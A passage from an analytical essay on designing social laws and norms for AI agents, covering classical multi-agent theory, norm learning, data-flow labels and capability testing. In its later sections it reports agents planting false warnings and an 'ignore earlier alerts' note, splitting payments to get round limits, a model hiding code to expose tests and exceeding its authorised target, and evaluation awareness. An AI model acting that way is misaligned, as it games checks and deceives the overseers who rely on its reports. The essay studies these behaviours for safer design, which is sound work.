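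Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models imitate without working out what the group enforces. This is hardly surprising for Direct Edit, where the model is prompted to make the message consistent with past conversations, which included the sonnets. The two designs that use refusals are the fairer test, and they failed too. To separate a habit from a norm, an agent has to know whether the group would have refused a message without the habit. If it has noticed four regular features and only one is a norm, it could leave out each in turn and see which omission brings a refusal. In these experiments the newcomer took part on a fixed schedule, and the researchers leave to later work the design of agents that choose when to observe and when to take part.

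The newcomer was always Gemma-3 4B, a small model from 2025, which limits the result. A stronger newcomer might infer the norm without a module. It would also have less reason to learn the norm, because it would gain less from the reasoning of the members, both of which were GPT-5 Nano. Wynn and colleagues report that memory alone failed even with a frontier model, Claude Sonnet, but this is hard to reconcile with their description of the newcomer.

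### Stronger models, and norms they already know

NormGym makes up for some of this, since Li and colleagues tested much stronger models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A newcomer shares a grid, laid out as a café, shop or similar place, with five to nine other agents. It has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. One of 50 arbitrary norms applies, which may close a zone or door, set a rhythm of moving and waiting, prescribe the shape of a queue, or reserve seats for agents with a certain shirt colour. When any agent breaks the norm, a red X marks that agent for one step.

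In the 1995 model a prohibited action leads nowhere. In NormGym the action goes ahead and costs the agent something. If ω is 1 when the newcomer has just broken the norm and 0 otherwise, its reward is

reward = task reward − λω,

where λ is the size of the penalty. The newcomer therefore can't discover the norm by checking which moves are possible.

After 200 steps, the researchers add the newcomer's final description of the norm to its prompt and test the newcomer in new episodes, half of them in a place it has not seen. Each episode is designed so that taking the shortest route breaks the norm. The best model completed its task without a violation in 55.3 per cent of episodes. Models sometimes corrected themselves after their own violations, but they learned little from watching others comply or receive penalties. Further training improved the models' competence only slightly and barely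 helped them learn from others.

Language models do much better with norms they have seen in training. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on 30 short stories about knocking before entering, littering, queueing, punctuality and giving up a seat to the elderly, with questions such as whether someone had broken the norm. On average, the models answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly, and 84 per cent when comic strips replaced the text. The study is small, and two of its authors set the correct answers. Still, these older models, such as GPT-4o, scored far higher than newer ones did in NormGym. Part of the difference is that answering questions about a story is easier than acting in a group. The rest fits Hadfield's distinction between knowing a set of norms and being able to learn new ones.

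The five models did worst on stories in which a bystander scolds other bystanders for failing to scold an offender. Hadfield and her colleagues want agents to help enforce norms as well as follow them, so this weakness matters for their proposal.

### No guarantee, and bad norms

A designer in the tradition of Shoham and Tennenholtz would object that agents that infer norms may each infer different ones, so no agent can rely on the others. Agents may also do harm while they learn. The models in NormGym learned mainly from their own penalties, so they usually had to break a norm before they could keep it. That is tolerable when the mistake is standing in the wrong place in a queue, but not when an agent has to disclose a customer's address to learn that it shouldn't.

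Agents may also learn bad norms. If the sellers in a market refused to trade with anyone who cut prices, a normatively competent agent would notice, raise its prices and perhaps join the boycott. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to choose or manipulate institutions for anti-social purposes. Wynn and colleagues warn that agents skilled at fitting in could use that skill to deceive and manipulate people in online groups.

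Supporters of norm-learning agents can fairly reply that a written law offers guarantees only for the cases it covers. If Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are right, an open-ended agent will keep meeting cases outside the law. In those cases, the fair comparison is between an agent that can interpret the situation and one that has no guidance.

On bad norms, they reply that agents should look beyond their neighbours' behaviour and find the institution that the group treats as authoritative, such as a court, a council or a village chief. People can hold an institution to account and change its rulings, and competent agents will then change their conduct without reprogramming. The price-fixing sellers are subject to competition law, so an agent that recognised the courts' authority would refuse to join them.

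Sarkar and colleagues' own experiments count against this reply. In one version of the village, all the villagers ignored the only chieftain and criticised anyone who obeyed him. With five such villagers, the newcomer's module led it to ignore him too. The researchers rightly count this as a success, because the task was to fit in. But the module measures authority by what the villagers criticise, so in a market where every seller ignores competition law, the same method would give the law almost no weight.

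### What the designer still has to fix

A designer who wants agents to obey courts but not cartels has to decide beforehand which institutions they should recognize. That decision is a rule fixed at design time, although it is much shorter than a list of norms. Other design-time rules are necessary for the same reason.

One question for agents that learn norms is who may penalize them. A learner treats a penalty as evidence about the norm, so anyone who can impose penalties can influence what it learns. In Wynn and colleagues' debates and in NormGym, the researchers made sure that every penalty was deserved. On an open platform, false reports like those in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* would also mislead any agent learning from the penalties.

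Like deterrence, learning from penalties requires agents that others can recognise. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that law has to build the machinery that produces and applies rules, as well as set the rules. One of her examples is a system for registering and identifying autonomous agents.

Even the modules contain design-time assumptions. The Theory of Mind prompt tells the model that the norm is a surface convention, such as a required symbol, and not a difference in reasoning or length, so an agent with that prompt would never find a norm about honesty.

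Finally, an agent that learns from its own penalties can't safely learn to avoid irreversible harm. A rule against such harm has to be in force before the agent's first attempt, as a built-in restriction or a boundary check. The agent can learn the group's other norms within those limits.

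## Whether states and actions can be listed in advance

The four views first disagree about whether a designer can list, before any agent runs, everything agents can do and every situation they can reach. Researchers who extend the classical theory assume such a list. Those who check tool calls need only a list of the calls. Supporters of sanctions state rules in prose and judge conduct afterwards. Those who want agents to learn norms think designers should put their effort elsewhere. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, developers should give AI the capacity to interpret the social processes that produce laws and norms, rather than align it with "laws and norms per se".

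The designer needs the list to prove that a law is useful. The proof requires a legal plan for every pair of focal states, and every execution of that plan must reach the destination. An execution is a sequence of states in which each state is a possible result of taking the planned action in the previous one. The result depends on what the other agents do, so the proof must cover every result that their legal actions could produce. If the list omits one of those actions, the proof omits some executions. This happened when the designer of the two-by-two grid forgot that robots can wait.

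Enforcing a law requires much less than designing one. A program needs only the current state and the condition attached to an action to decide whether that action is legal now. A designer must know all the states and actions to check that a law is useful, and must also search through the possible laws to find a useful one.

The newest extension of the theory has the same requirement. Fernandez and colleagues let each agent plan as if it were alone, but the designer still has to solve decision problems that cover every combination of the agents' positions. On a grid of 20 cells, two agents have 400 combinations and ten have about ten trillion. Fernandez and colleagues also leave the automatic search for good laws to future work.

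### The cost of finding a law

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in *n*, the number of states an agent can be in. A computer can check a proposed law in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. But no known method finds a law that quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Shoham and Tennenholtz's proof turns 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a problem of designing a law. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "*x*, or *y*, or not *z*", and the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause holds. The proof builds an agent with one state for each clause, plus a final state. To move on from a clause, the agent takes an action named after one of the clause's three options, and this works only if the law forbids the opposite action outright. A law that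 gets the agent past one clause with *x* must therefore forbid *not x*, so the agent can't use *not x* to get past another. An extra action always takes the agent back to the start. If the first and last states are focal, a useful law exists exactly when the clauses have a solution, so a fast way to find useful laws would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

*Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) allows more expressive conditions about what groups of agents could bring about, such as "no group of agents can force a leak from here". Finding a law under these conditions is still NP-complete. The paper's model also has a finite set of actions.

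Shoham and Tennenholtz identified a case in which the search takes only polynomial time. The agent must consist of about log *n* components, each with a small fixed number of states. A robot might have one component for its location, one for its orientation and one for its arm position. Each change in a component must also depend on only a few laws. A rule about closing windows, for instance, does not affect where the robot is. Under these conditions there are few enough possible laws for a computer to try them all.

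This is of limited help for agents with many components, because the time is polynomial in *n*, and *n* grows exponentially with the number of components. An agent with 30 yes-or-no components has 2³⁰ states, or about a billion. If the search took *n*² steps, a computer that performed a billion steps a second would need more than 36 years, and a thirty-first component would quadruple that. Thirty components is not many for a software agent, which might need one for each file it could have open. A workflow with twelve steps, each either done or not done, has only 4,096 states, and the same search would take a fraction of a second.

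### How many messages there are

A message is a much larger problem. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and a message has 1,000, the number of possible messages is

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

A language-model agent has too many possible messages and states to list one by one in advance. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ made sense, 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ would remain, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. There are even more states, since an agent's state includes its prompt and there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100,000 tokens.

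A law can cover any number of actions with one condition if a program can test the condition and the actions it groups together are alike in every way that matters to the law. The shop's refund rule, for example, covered every amount over $100 with a single inequality. Messages are harder to group this way than amounts of money, because a single "not" can reverse what a message causes its reader to do, and the same message can affect two readers differently.

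The effect of a message can also change while the agents run. Bădică and colleagues describe studies in which populations of language-model agents settled on shared conventions without central direction. Some populations developed a strong bias towards one option even though no individual agent started with a preference for it. Such a convention affects how agents respond to one another, so it belongs in the description of the state, but a designer can't list it before it exists.

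### Grouping actions into types

Designers usually get around this problem by grouping actions into a few types, such as "send a message" or "make a payment", and writing the law for the types. Tennenholtz and Madmon describe a research framework that does something similar for bargaining, negotiation and persuasion between language models. It reduces each game to a few parameters: the number of rounds, what each side knows about the other's preferences, and whether the two exchange free dialogue or structured messages. Whatever a buyer and seller say, they either trade at some price or don't, so researchers can measure efficiency and fairness without listing the conversations. But the form of communication strongly affected the results, which suggests that recording only that the two sides talked leaves out something important.

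The 1995 model can handle types of action because its transition function returns a set of states. A designer can treat "post publicly" as one action whose possible results include those of every post. A guarantee proved for the type then holds for each post. But the set of results may be so broad that the designer can prove very little.

Suppose an office assistant may read a private file and may also post on the company's public website. Either action is harmless alone, but an agent that does both can leak the file. The designer's model has just two states, *working* and *leaked*, and reading the file leaves the agent in *working*. Posting may also leave it there, or it may lead to *leaked* if the agent has read the file before. The model doesn't record whether it has, so

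*T*(working, post, *sl*) = {working, leaked}

for any law *sl* that permits both reading and posting. If the designer leaves *leaked* out of the set, the proof succeeds but its conclusion is false. If the designer keeps it in, the only way to rule out a leak is to ban posting, or to ban reading so that no post can contain the file. A program that checks each call separately would let both through.

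### Harm from steps that are each permitted

Such combinations have already caused trouble in tests. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of whether models that write safe text also make safe tool calls, judges each call separately against that call's own conditions. The paper acknowledges that this misses some cases. For example, a model may query a patient list and a medication database, neither of which is forbidden, and combine the results into information it should not have. The paper also cites earlier work in which individually harmless calls added up to a harmful sequence in over 90 per cent of attacks. Those attacks were deliberate, so the figure does not estimate how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

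Agents can also get round limits without an attacker's involvement. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents in a simulated financial system with fixed limits, where every violation could be identified without dispute. Some agents worked out multi-step strategies to get round the limits without being prompted to. We can't tell from one simulated system how common this is, but limits on single actions are clearly vulnerable. A cap on each payment, for example, does not stop an agent from splitting one large payment into ten small ones.

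Two surveys describe the problem more broadly. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) warns that agents may combine tools in ways that bypass access controls. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists milder cases, such as floods of notifications and duplicate support tickets, where each action is reasonable but their combined effect is not. It concludes that permissions have to hold over the whole run.

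### Carrying history in the state

The designer can repair the office assistant's law by adding the relevant history to the state. A label records whether the agent's prompt contains private data. Reading the private file sets the label, and clearing the prompt removes it. The table shows the state after each action.

| Current state | Read the private file | Post publicly | Clear the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
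| clean | private | clean | clean |
| private | private | the law prohibits this | clean |

In the 1995 form, this law has the single constraint (post, *the prompt contains private data*). If *clean* and *private* are the focal states, an agent can get from *clean* to *private* by reading the file and return by clearing its prompt. The law is therefore useful, and no legal sequence of actions leaks the file. If an agent could not clear its prompt, it could never post again after reading the file, and the law would not be useful.

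The checking program looks up one label instead of reading the posts, so the rule covers all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible posts. The designer doesn't have to predict the route from file to website, because a rule against moving data from a private source to a public destination also covers routes that an agent invents while it runs, as long as the labels follow the data. Computer security has used such labels since the 1970s.

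Similar additions deal with the other cases. One label can stop an agent that holds the patient list from querying the medication database, and another can stop an agent that holds medication data from querying the patient list. A running total prevents split payments, and a counter limits notifications. The shop's refund law already worked this way, since it required that the order had no earlier refund.

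Labels have three costs:

- **Unnecessary refusals.** A language model can draw on anything in its prompt, and no one can reliably tell which parts influenced a given sentence. The label therefore has to apply to everything the agent writes. After reading the private file, the assistant can't even post the office's opening hours until it clears its prompt.
- **More states.** Thirty separate labels have about a billion combinations. This affects the proof far more than the enforcement, because the checking program looks up only the labels that matter for the current call.
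- **Coverage.** If the assistant saves a summary of the file in a shared folder, the summary needs a label too, and so does the prompt of any agent that reads it. A single store without labels, such as an old wiki, lets private data through. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* adds that the cause of a failure is hard to isolate in long tool sequences, especially when several agents work together, so the operator may struggle to find the gap.

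The designer could instead write laws that refer directly to the past, such as "an agent may post only if it has never read the file". Galimullin and Kuijer expect such laws to be "far harder" to find than their own. Labels make these laws unnecessary by recording the relevant part of the past in the current state. But the designer must decide beforehand which facts to record, and a label for private data won't help if the harm comes from combining two public sources.

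### Rules about what a program will do

Some rules depend on what a program will do when it runs, and agents that write code constantly produce new programs. Suppose a checker has to read any program an agent writes and decide whether running it would ever delete the customer database. A theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 rules out a checker that is always right. The theorem covers properties of what a program computes, not of how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

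A similar argument works for the database:

1. Suppose an exact checker exists.
2. Take any program *P* that cannot touch the database, and write a new program *Q* that runs *P* and then deletes the database.
3. *Q* deletes the database if *P* eventually finishes, and otherwise never gets that far.
4. The checker's verdict on *Q* therefore reveals whether *P* ever finishes.
5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the exact checker cannot exist.

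A checker that always gives a verdict must therefore reject some lawful programs or allow some unlawful ones. AgentSpec's rules for risky code did both. Better rules could reduce both kinds of error, but a checker that never makes one kind will always make some of the other. A designer who can't tolerate a deleted database will choose a checker that rejects some lawful programs.

The theorem applies to programs with unlimited time and memory, so a designer can partly avoid its limits by restricting both. The system could run the program for at most a minute on an isolated copy of the data and then inspect the copy. This would show what the program did in that minute, but not what it would do on a later date or in response to an outside service that the copy can't reproduce.

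Often the rule needs no prediction. A program can delete a file only through a request to the operating system, which can block it, just as the Codex sandbox blocks changes to protected files. Programs can make only a few hundred kinds of request, all documented, so the designer can write a complete law for them without knowing anything about the program. The disadvantage is that a request may be blocked partway through a run, after the program has changed other things.

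### A short list of actions and a lot of text

Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025), in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, reject fixed lists of tasks and interaction patterns altogether. They point out that language-model agents "invent new interaction protocols", and they welcome this unpredictability. Their subject is the simulation of human societies, where surprises are valuable. An operator responsible for payments wants to avoid surprises, and needs to know how much a short list of actions can control when some of those actions contain free text.

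*TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, offers some evidence. Each run starts with 20 language-model agents on a 50 × 50 grid. They eat food to gain energy, and die when their energy runs out or after 100 steps. They have ten actions: moving, giving energy to a neighbour, taking energy from a neighbour, reproducing, and creating, picking up, dropping, giving away, modifying or destroying a text note. At each step, an agent can choose only from the actions possible where it stands. In the 1995 notation, one of these limits would be a constraint pairing *take energy* with the condition *no agent is nearby*. Agents can also send messages to others nearby. A note can have up to 500 tokens, which at the vocabulary size used above allows 10²⁵⁰⁰ different notes.

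In the main version, the agents had minimal guidance and no other set task, and they used the notes to organise themselves. They wrote shared protocols for distributing energy and guides that assigned roles to agents with different personalities. In one run, an agent left a note ordering all agents to report to a certain cell and threatening those who stayed away. Agents responded with manifestos for free collaboration, and a later note threatened unauthorised collaborators with "destruction". One agent left a false warning that food was scarce in the south, and its recorded reasoning was that this would give it a clear path. Another told readers to ignore all earlier alerts, which resembles the prompt injections that attackers plant in web pages and emails.

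In one variant, agents could write notes but not perceive them. Groups in this variant had the lowest scores for collective memory and division of labour, and the population split into the most communities. It also had the most shared norms per community, because agents who could not perceive notes could still spread norms through messages.

These results are tentative because each variant had only five runs, language models classified the agents' conduct, and the agents ran on a fairly small model. Deception and aggression were rare. Still, the notes are examples of conduct that nobody could have predicted from the ten actions.

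None of it broke the rules of the grid, though. No agent could take energy from a distance, however forceful a note was. A plan that is certain to work under the 1995 definition works whatever the other agents legally do, including any legal action they were persuaded to take. If the designers had removed the action of taking energy, agents could not have stolen it, even if a manifesto had persuaded them to try.

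However, text can make an agent abandon a plan that would have worked. The false warning could keep readers from the food only by persuading them not to go. A useful law guarantees that a good plan exists, and the robots of 1995 then followed the plan their programmer had chosen. A language-model agent instead decides again at each step what to do, after reading whatever others have left for it. The designers also can't write a law against false warnings in terms of the ten actions, because creating a note is the same action whether the note is true or false.

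### Which rules survive without a full list

A rule can still work without a full list of actions if every route to the forbidden outcome passes through a short list of points that the designer knows. These include:

- limits on the arguments of a tool call, such as the amount or recipient of a payment
- rules that refuse any call the designer has not listed
- limits on totals and counts
- label rules about which data may go where
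- refusals by the operating system when a program requests a protected action

In each case the designer lists tools, data sources, exits or types of request, but doesn't need to list the messages and programs. The rule depends on that shorter list being complete. An operator who builds the whole platform can complete the list, but probably can't if agents have an unrestricted command line and open internet access.

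Rules about what a text means cannot be expressed in this form, nor can rules that require an exact prediction of what arbitrary code will do. The guarantee that agents can reach their goals can hold for goals such as reaching a cell or completing a payment, if the designer has listed every action that could interfere. It cannot cover closing a negotiation, because that depends on what another agent comes to believe.

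Even for the rules that survive, it is an open question whether capable agents will find routes that the shorter list leaves out. The tests of Progent and AgentSpec measured how many attacks or risky actions the checks stopped. A more decisive experiment would begin with a law written for types of action and labels, and a proof of which outcomes the law makes impossible and which goals every agent can reach. Researchers would then reward strong agents for getting round the law on a realistic platform over long runs, and count the supposedly impossible outcomes that occurred and the legitimate tasks that the law blocked. Even a few of those outcomes would show that the list was incomplete, while finding none over many runs would be good evidence that types and labels are enough for platforms of that kind.

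Galimullin and Kuijer search for a law that achieves a goal in one fully specified model. They leave open the problem of finding a law that achieves it in every model, which they expect to take far more computation. A method that worked for a broad class of models, such as all platforms with the same exits but different agents and tools behind them, could reduce the need for a complete list of states and actions, because it would let a designer prove a guarantee without knowing those details.

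## Whether a law can be written for agents of unknown capability

Even a complete list of actions leaves out how well each agent can perform them. Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote in 1995 that any system of laws "must assume certain capabilities on the part of agents". Their ban on littering in public places, for example, requires agents that can recognise litter and tell public places from private ones. An agent without these abilities may break the law while trying to follow it.

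A law can also fail because an agent is more capable than the designer expected. An agent that can throw a bag over a high wall can obey the ban and still fill a private garden with garbage.

### What the traffic laws assume

Shoham and Tennenholtz give five traffic laws for robots on an *n* × *n* grid, because the best law depends on what the robots can do. Traffic Law 1 is for robots that can't sense one another. It keeps every robot moving along a fixed circuit of the whole grid, so the distance between robots along the circuit never changes and they can't collide.

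Traffic Law 2 sets up one-way lanes for robots that can sense others one cell away. At a junction, each robot must give way to any that arrived earlier. If two arrive together, the one moving along a column goes first. A robot without sensors can't follow these junction rules because it can't detect whether another robot is waiting.

A law can also improve on the fixed circuit without sensing. Under Traffic Law 5, the robots start on the bottom row, then run laps of equal length. Each lap goes from near the bottom right corner to the top left by any shortest route, then along the top row and down the right-hand side. A robot's distance along the lap depends only on when it began, so two robots never share a cell. However, a robot with several errands may need several laps, since it can move only up and left on the part of the lap where it chooses its route.

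The table shows how long a trip that needs 50 steps on an empty grid can take on a shared grid of 100 × 100 cells.

| Law | What every robot must be able to do | Steps for the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic Law 1 | keep moving at the common speed | up to nearly 10,000 |
| Traffic Law 5 | keep moving at the common speed | up to 400 |
| Traffic Law 2 | sense neighbours, stop and restart | about 250, plus a term that matters less on larger grids |

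All three laws assume that the robots move at the same speed. Shoham and Tennenholtz redesign Traffic Law 2 for robots with different preferred speeds by giving each lane its own speed. If preferences range from 1 to 5 and the lanes come in four speeds, a robot spends most of its trip within 1 of the speed it prefers. The redesign treats speed as a choice. In a footnote, Shoham and Tennenholtz set aside the case of a robot that can't reach a speed that suits another, calling it "an extreme case". Such differences in ability are common among language-model agents from different makers.

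### An agent that moves too fast

On the two-by-two grid, the clockwise-only law was safe for two agents that each moved one cell per step. Suppose red can now move two cells per step.

| | Blue, one cell per step | Red, two cells per step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | northwest | southeast |
| After step 1 | northeast | northwest |
| After step 2 | southeast | southeast |

Red reaches its goal after one step, but the grid has no waiting action, so red has to keep moving. On the second step, red and blue both land in blue's destination. Both have moved only clockwise, and blue could not have avoided the collision either, because the law allowed it only one move from each cell.

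Other mixtures of speeds also lead to collisions unless the speeds differ by a multiple of four. The cells are numbered clockwise from 0 to 3, with blue starting in cell 0 and red in cell 2. If blue moves *a* cells per step and red moves *b*, they are in the same cell after *t* steps whenever (*a* − *b*) × *t* leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. If the speeds differ by 1 or 3, the agents collide on the second step, and if they differ by 2, on the first. A proof for agents of equal speed is therefore almost no guide to a mixed pair.

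The law's four constraints forbid single moves in the wrong direction but don't cover double moves. The designer can repair the law by requiring every agent to move exactly one cell per step. Red then needs two steps to reach its goal instead of one. The repaired law also excludes any agent that can't move that slowly.

### What tests show about current agents

A designer who wants to avoid such surprises needs to know what the agents can do. The best-known measurements are in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long those people take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

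*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, so a law written for this year's agents may soon have to govern much more capable ones.

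It is hard to tell how much more capable one agent is than another from the lengths of the tasks they can complete. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller gain than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

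The horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated them to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Counting the people who failed a task raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's own account of the update, add that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

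Even an exact horizon would not be enough for the designer of a law, because it averages over very different abilities. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon is about two hours, always succeeded on a third of tasks close to that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar spread. By October, agents completed 46 per cent of the company's research tasks that take a person two to four hours. By type of task, they succeeded on 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves finished models to users. The shop needs to know whether an agent can tell a customer's address from other text, which no average over software tasks can show.

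Some results suggest that tests overstate what agents can do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research institute. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. Models also remain weaker where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. Agents may therefore struggle with laws whose conditions call for judgment, such as an instruction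 to respect users' privacy.

Other evidence suggests that tests can understate ability. A model's score depends on the software that supplies its tools and runs its loop, so METR tries several arrangements on a small set of tasks before the main test. A poor choice would hide what the model can do. In January, METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software, and its estimates for 14 models changed too.

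A model that recognises a test might also perform below its ability. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. This makes a low score harder to trust, though it doesn't prove that the model held anything back. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the work needed to rule this out for GPT-5. METR used an AI system to review the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading.

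The clearest parallel to the fast agent is METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reports that the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how the testers treated its attempts to cheat. They detected such attempts more often than in any other public model they had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests it was supposed to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The testers had set rules for the environment, but the model could do things there that they had not planned for.

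### When the model or its tools change

Replacing an agent's model can change both its conduct and its speed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is authorised to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in the released product, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is the company's own test, but it suggests that a law designed around one model's behaviour may not suit its successor.

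The same release made agents faster. With GPT-6 Astra and the updated Codex software around it, agents completed tasks on a web-browsing benchmark 1.9 times as fast as before, close to the doubled speed of the red agent. If the shop's refund agent, working without pause, had been sending its supervisor 20 requests an hour for refunds over $100, it would now send 38. The refund rule and the tools would be unchanged, but the rule relied on a supervisor who had three minutes for each request and would now have about a minute and a half.

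### Laws for a range of abilities

A designer who can't measure the agents' abilities could write a law that works for every ability in some range. Fernandez and colleagues give the extreme example of limiting autonomous vehicles to 10 miles per hour. Any car can obey this law and plan for it, so each car does nearly as well among others as it would alone under the law. But even alone it would do poorly, since a 60-mile trip would take six hours.

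To compute α, the designer must know the chances of each action's results, and these depend on the agents' abilities. Fernandez and colleagues contrast their method with work on robust Markov games, which deals with uncertainty about the model itself. The two could be combined. If 𝒫 is the set of models that the designer thinks possible, agent *i* is sure of an average reward of at least

the smallest value of α(*P*) × *E*ᵢ(*P*) over all *P* in 𝒫,

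as long as every agent obeys and plans as the method assumes. In an invented example, a law that allows any speed guarantees each agent 10 if all agents are equally fast and 0 if they aren't, while a law that fixes the speed guarantees 6 in both cases. A designer who is certain that speeds are equal should choose the first law, and one who isn't should choose the second. Adding possibilities to 𝒫 can lower the guarantee but never raise it, so the less the designer knows, the less the law can promise.

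Tennenholtz and Madmon would avoid some of this loss by giving different rules to different kinds of agent, but the designer then has to know each agent's kind.

On a platform, a boundary check can enforce the upper end of the range. If the platform forwards at most ten requests a minute from each agent, an agent that could send a thousand affects the others no more than one that can send ten, so the designer doesn't have to measure the agent's speed. The same approach works for amounts of money, volumes of data and the number of tools. It doesn't work for abilities that an agent uses within a permitted action. A limit of ten messages a minute does not limit how persuasive each message is, and a rule about which records an agent may read does not limit what it can infer from them.

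A limit also does not help an agent that is too weak to follow the law. To include such an agent, the law must demand less, as Traffic Law 1 does, but then more capable agents cannot use abilities that the law does not account for.

### Verifying again after each change

Another reply is to prove the law for the agents as they are now and repeat the proof whenever they change. Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, worked this out for agents that learn. Each agent's plan is a finite-state machine, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. The procedure runs as follows:

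1. Before the agents start, a program checks that their plans satisfy a required property, such as "Never delete a user's file". It searches every state the plans can reach.
2. The agents run, and a learning method alters a plan when conditions change.
3. The program checks the altered plan. If the plan violates the property, the program returns an example of how, and the agent uses this to choose another change or repair the plan.

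Gordon's example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. One rover collects samples, the other carries them to the lander, and the lander sends data to Earth. The rovers' plans have two states each and the lander's has three, so a property of the whole team involves 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states. Each additional agent multiplies this number, as on the robots' grid.

Since agents may have little time to wait for a check, Gordon looked for ways to avoid repeating the full check when a plan changes. Some learning methods can never violate certain classes of property, so they need no new check. For the others, Gordon's algorithms recheck only what the change could have affected, and one of them was up to half a billion times as fast as a full check. If a property holds for every sequence of actions a plan allows, it still holds after a change that only removes sequences. Progent's solver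 uses the same logic when it automatically approves a new policy that only narrows an agent's permissions.

A language-model agent has no finite-state plan to check. Its behaviour depends on its prompt and on the model's billions of parameters, all of which change when an operator replaces the model. The designer can still verify the tools, limits and labels around the agent, and can repeat the proof when an operator adds a tool, since that changes the list of actions. Replacing only the model leaves the list unchanged, so a repeated proof gives the same result. The proof would not account for a faster agent unless someone had measured the new speed and entered it in the formal description of the environment.

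### Testing agents before they join

A platform could make those measurements itself and admit only agents that pass. Such tests are much better at screening out agents that are too weak for a law than agents that are too strong for it. If a law needs agents that can recognise customers' addresses, the platform can show each applicant a large sample of text and count the mistakes, and a good score is direct evidence of the ability. But if the platform wants to exclude agents that can break out of its sandbox, an applicant's failure to break out during a test is only weak evidence that it can't. The testers may have used a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time, or the agent may not have tried.

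Testing for a required ability also takes many trials if the law needs high reliability. If an agent makes a mistake with probability *p* on each independent trial, its chance of completing *N* trials without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For *p* = 1 per cent and *N* = 300, that is about 5 per cent, so 300 flawless trials are reasonable evidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. Equally strong evidence that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. METR gives a related reason for not publishing horizons at 99 per cent reliability, saying that they would need many more tasks and be more sensitive to faulty ones.

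Broad testing appears to take substantial work. Each METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR's page listed three released models that it had not measured. A platform's test could be much narrower and take much less work, but it would apply only to the combination of model, instructions and tools tested, and an owner could replace the model the next day. The platform would have to detect such changes or require owners to report them.

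*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a registry that admits agents without testing their abilities. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, and standard registration adds a defined legal status with certain protections. Full registration requires someone to post a surety bond, money set aside to cover the agent's obligations, and to accept a procedure for settling disputes. These requirements make victims more likely to be compensated, even for harm that nobody foresaw. But the right size for the bond depends on how much harm the agent could do, which is hard to estimate when its abilities are unknown. Werbach expects the registry to provide information that insurers need, but this would help only if past claims are a guide to what newer models can do.

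### A test across generations of models

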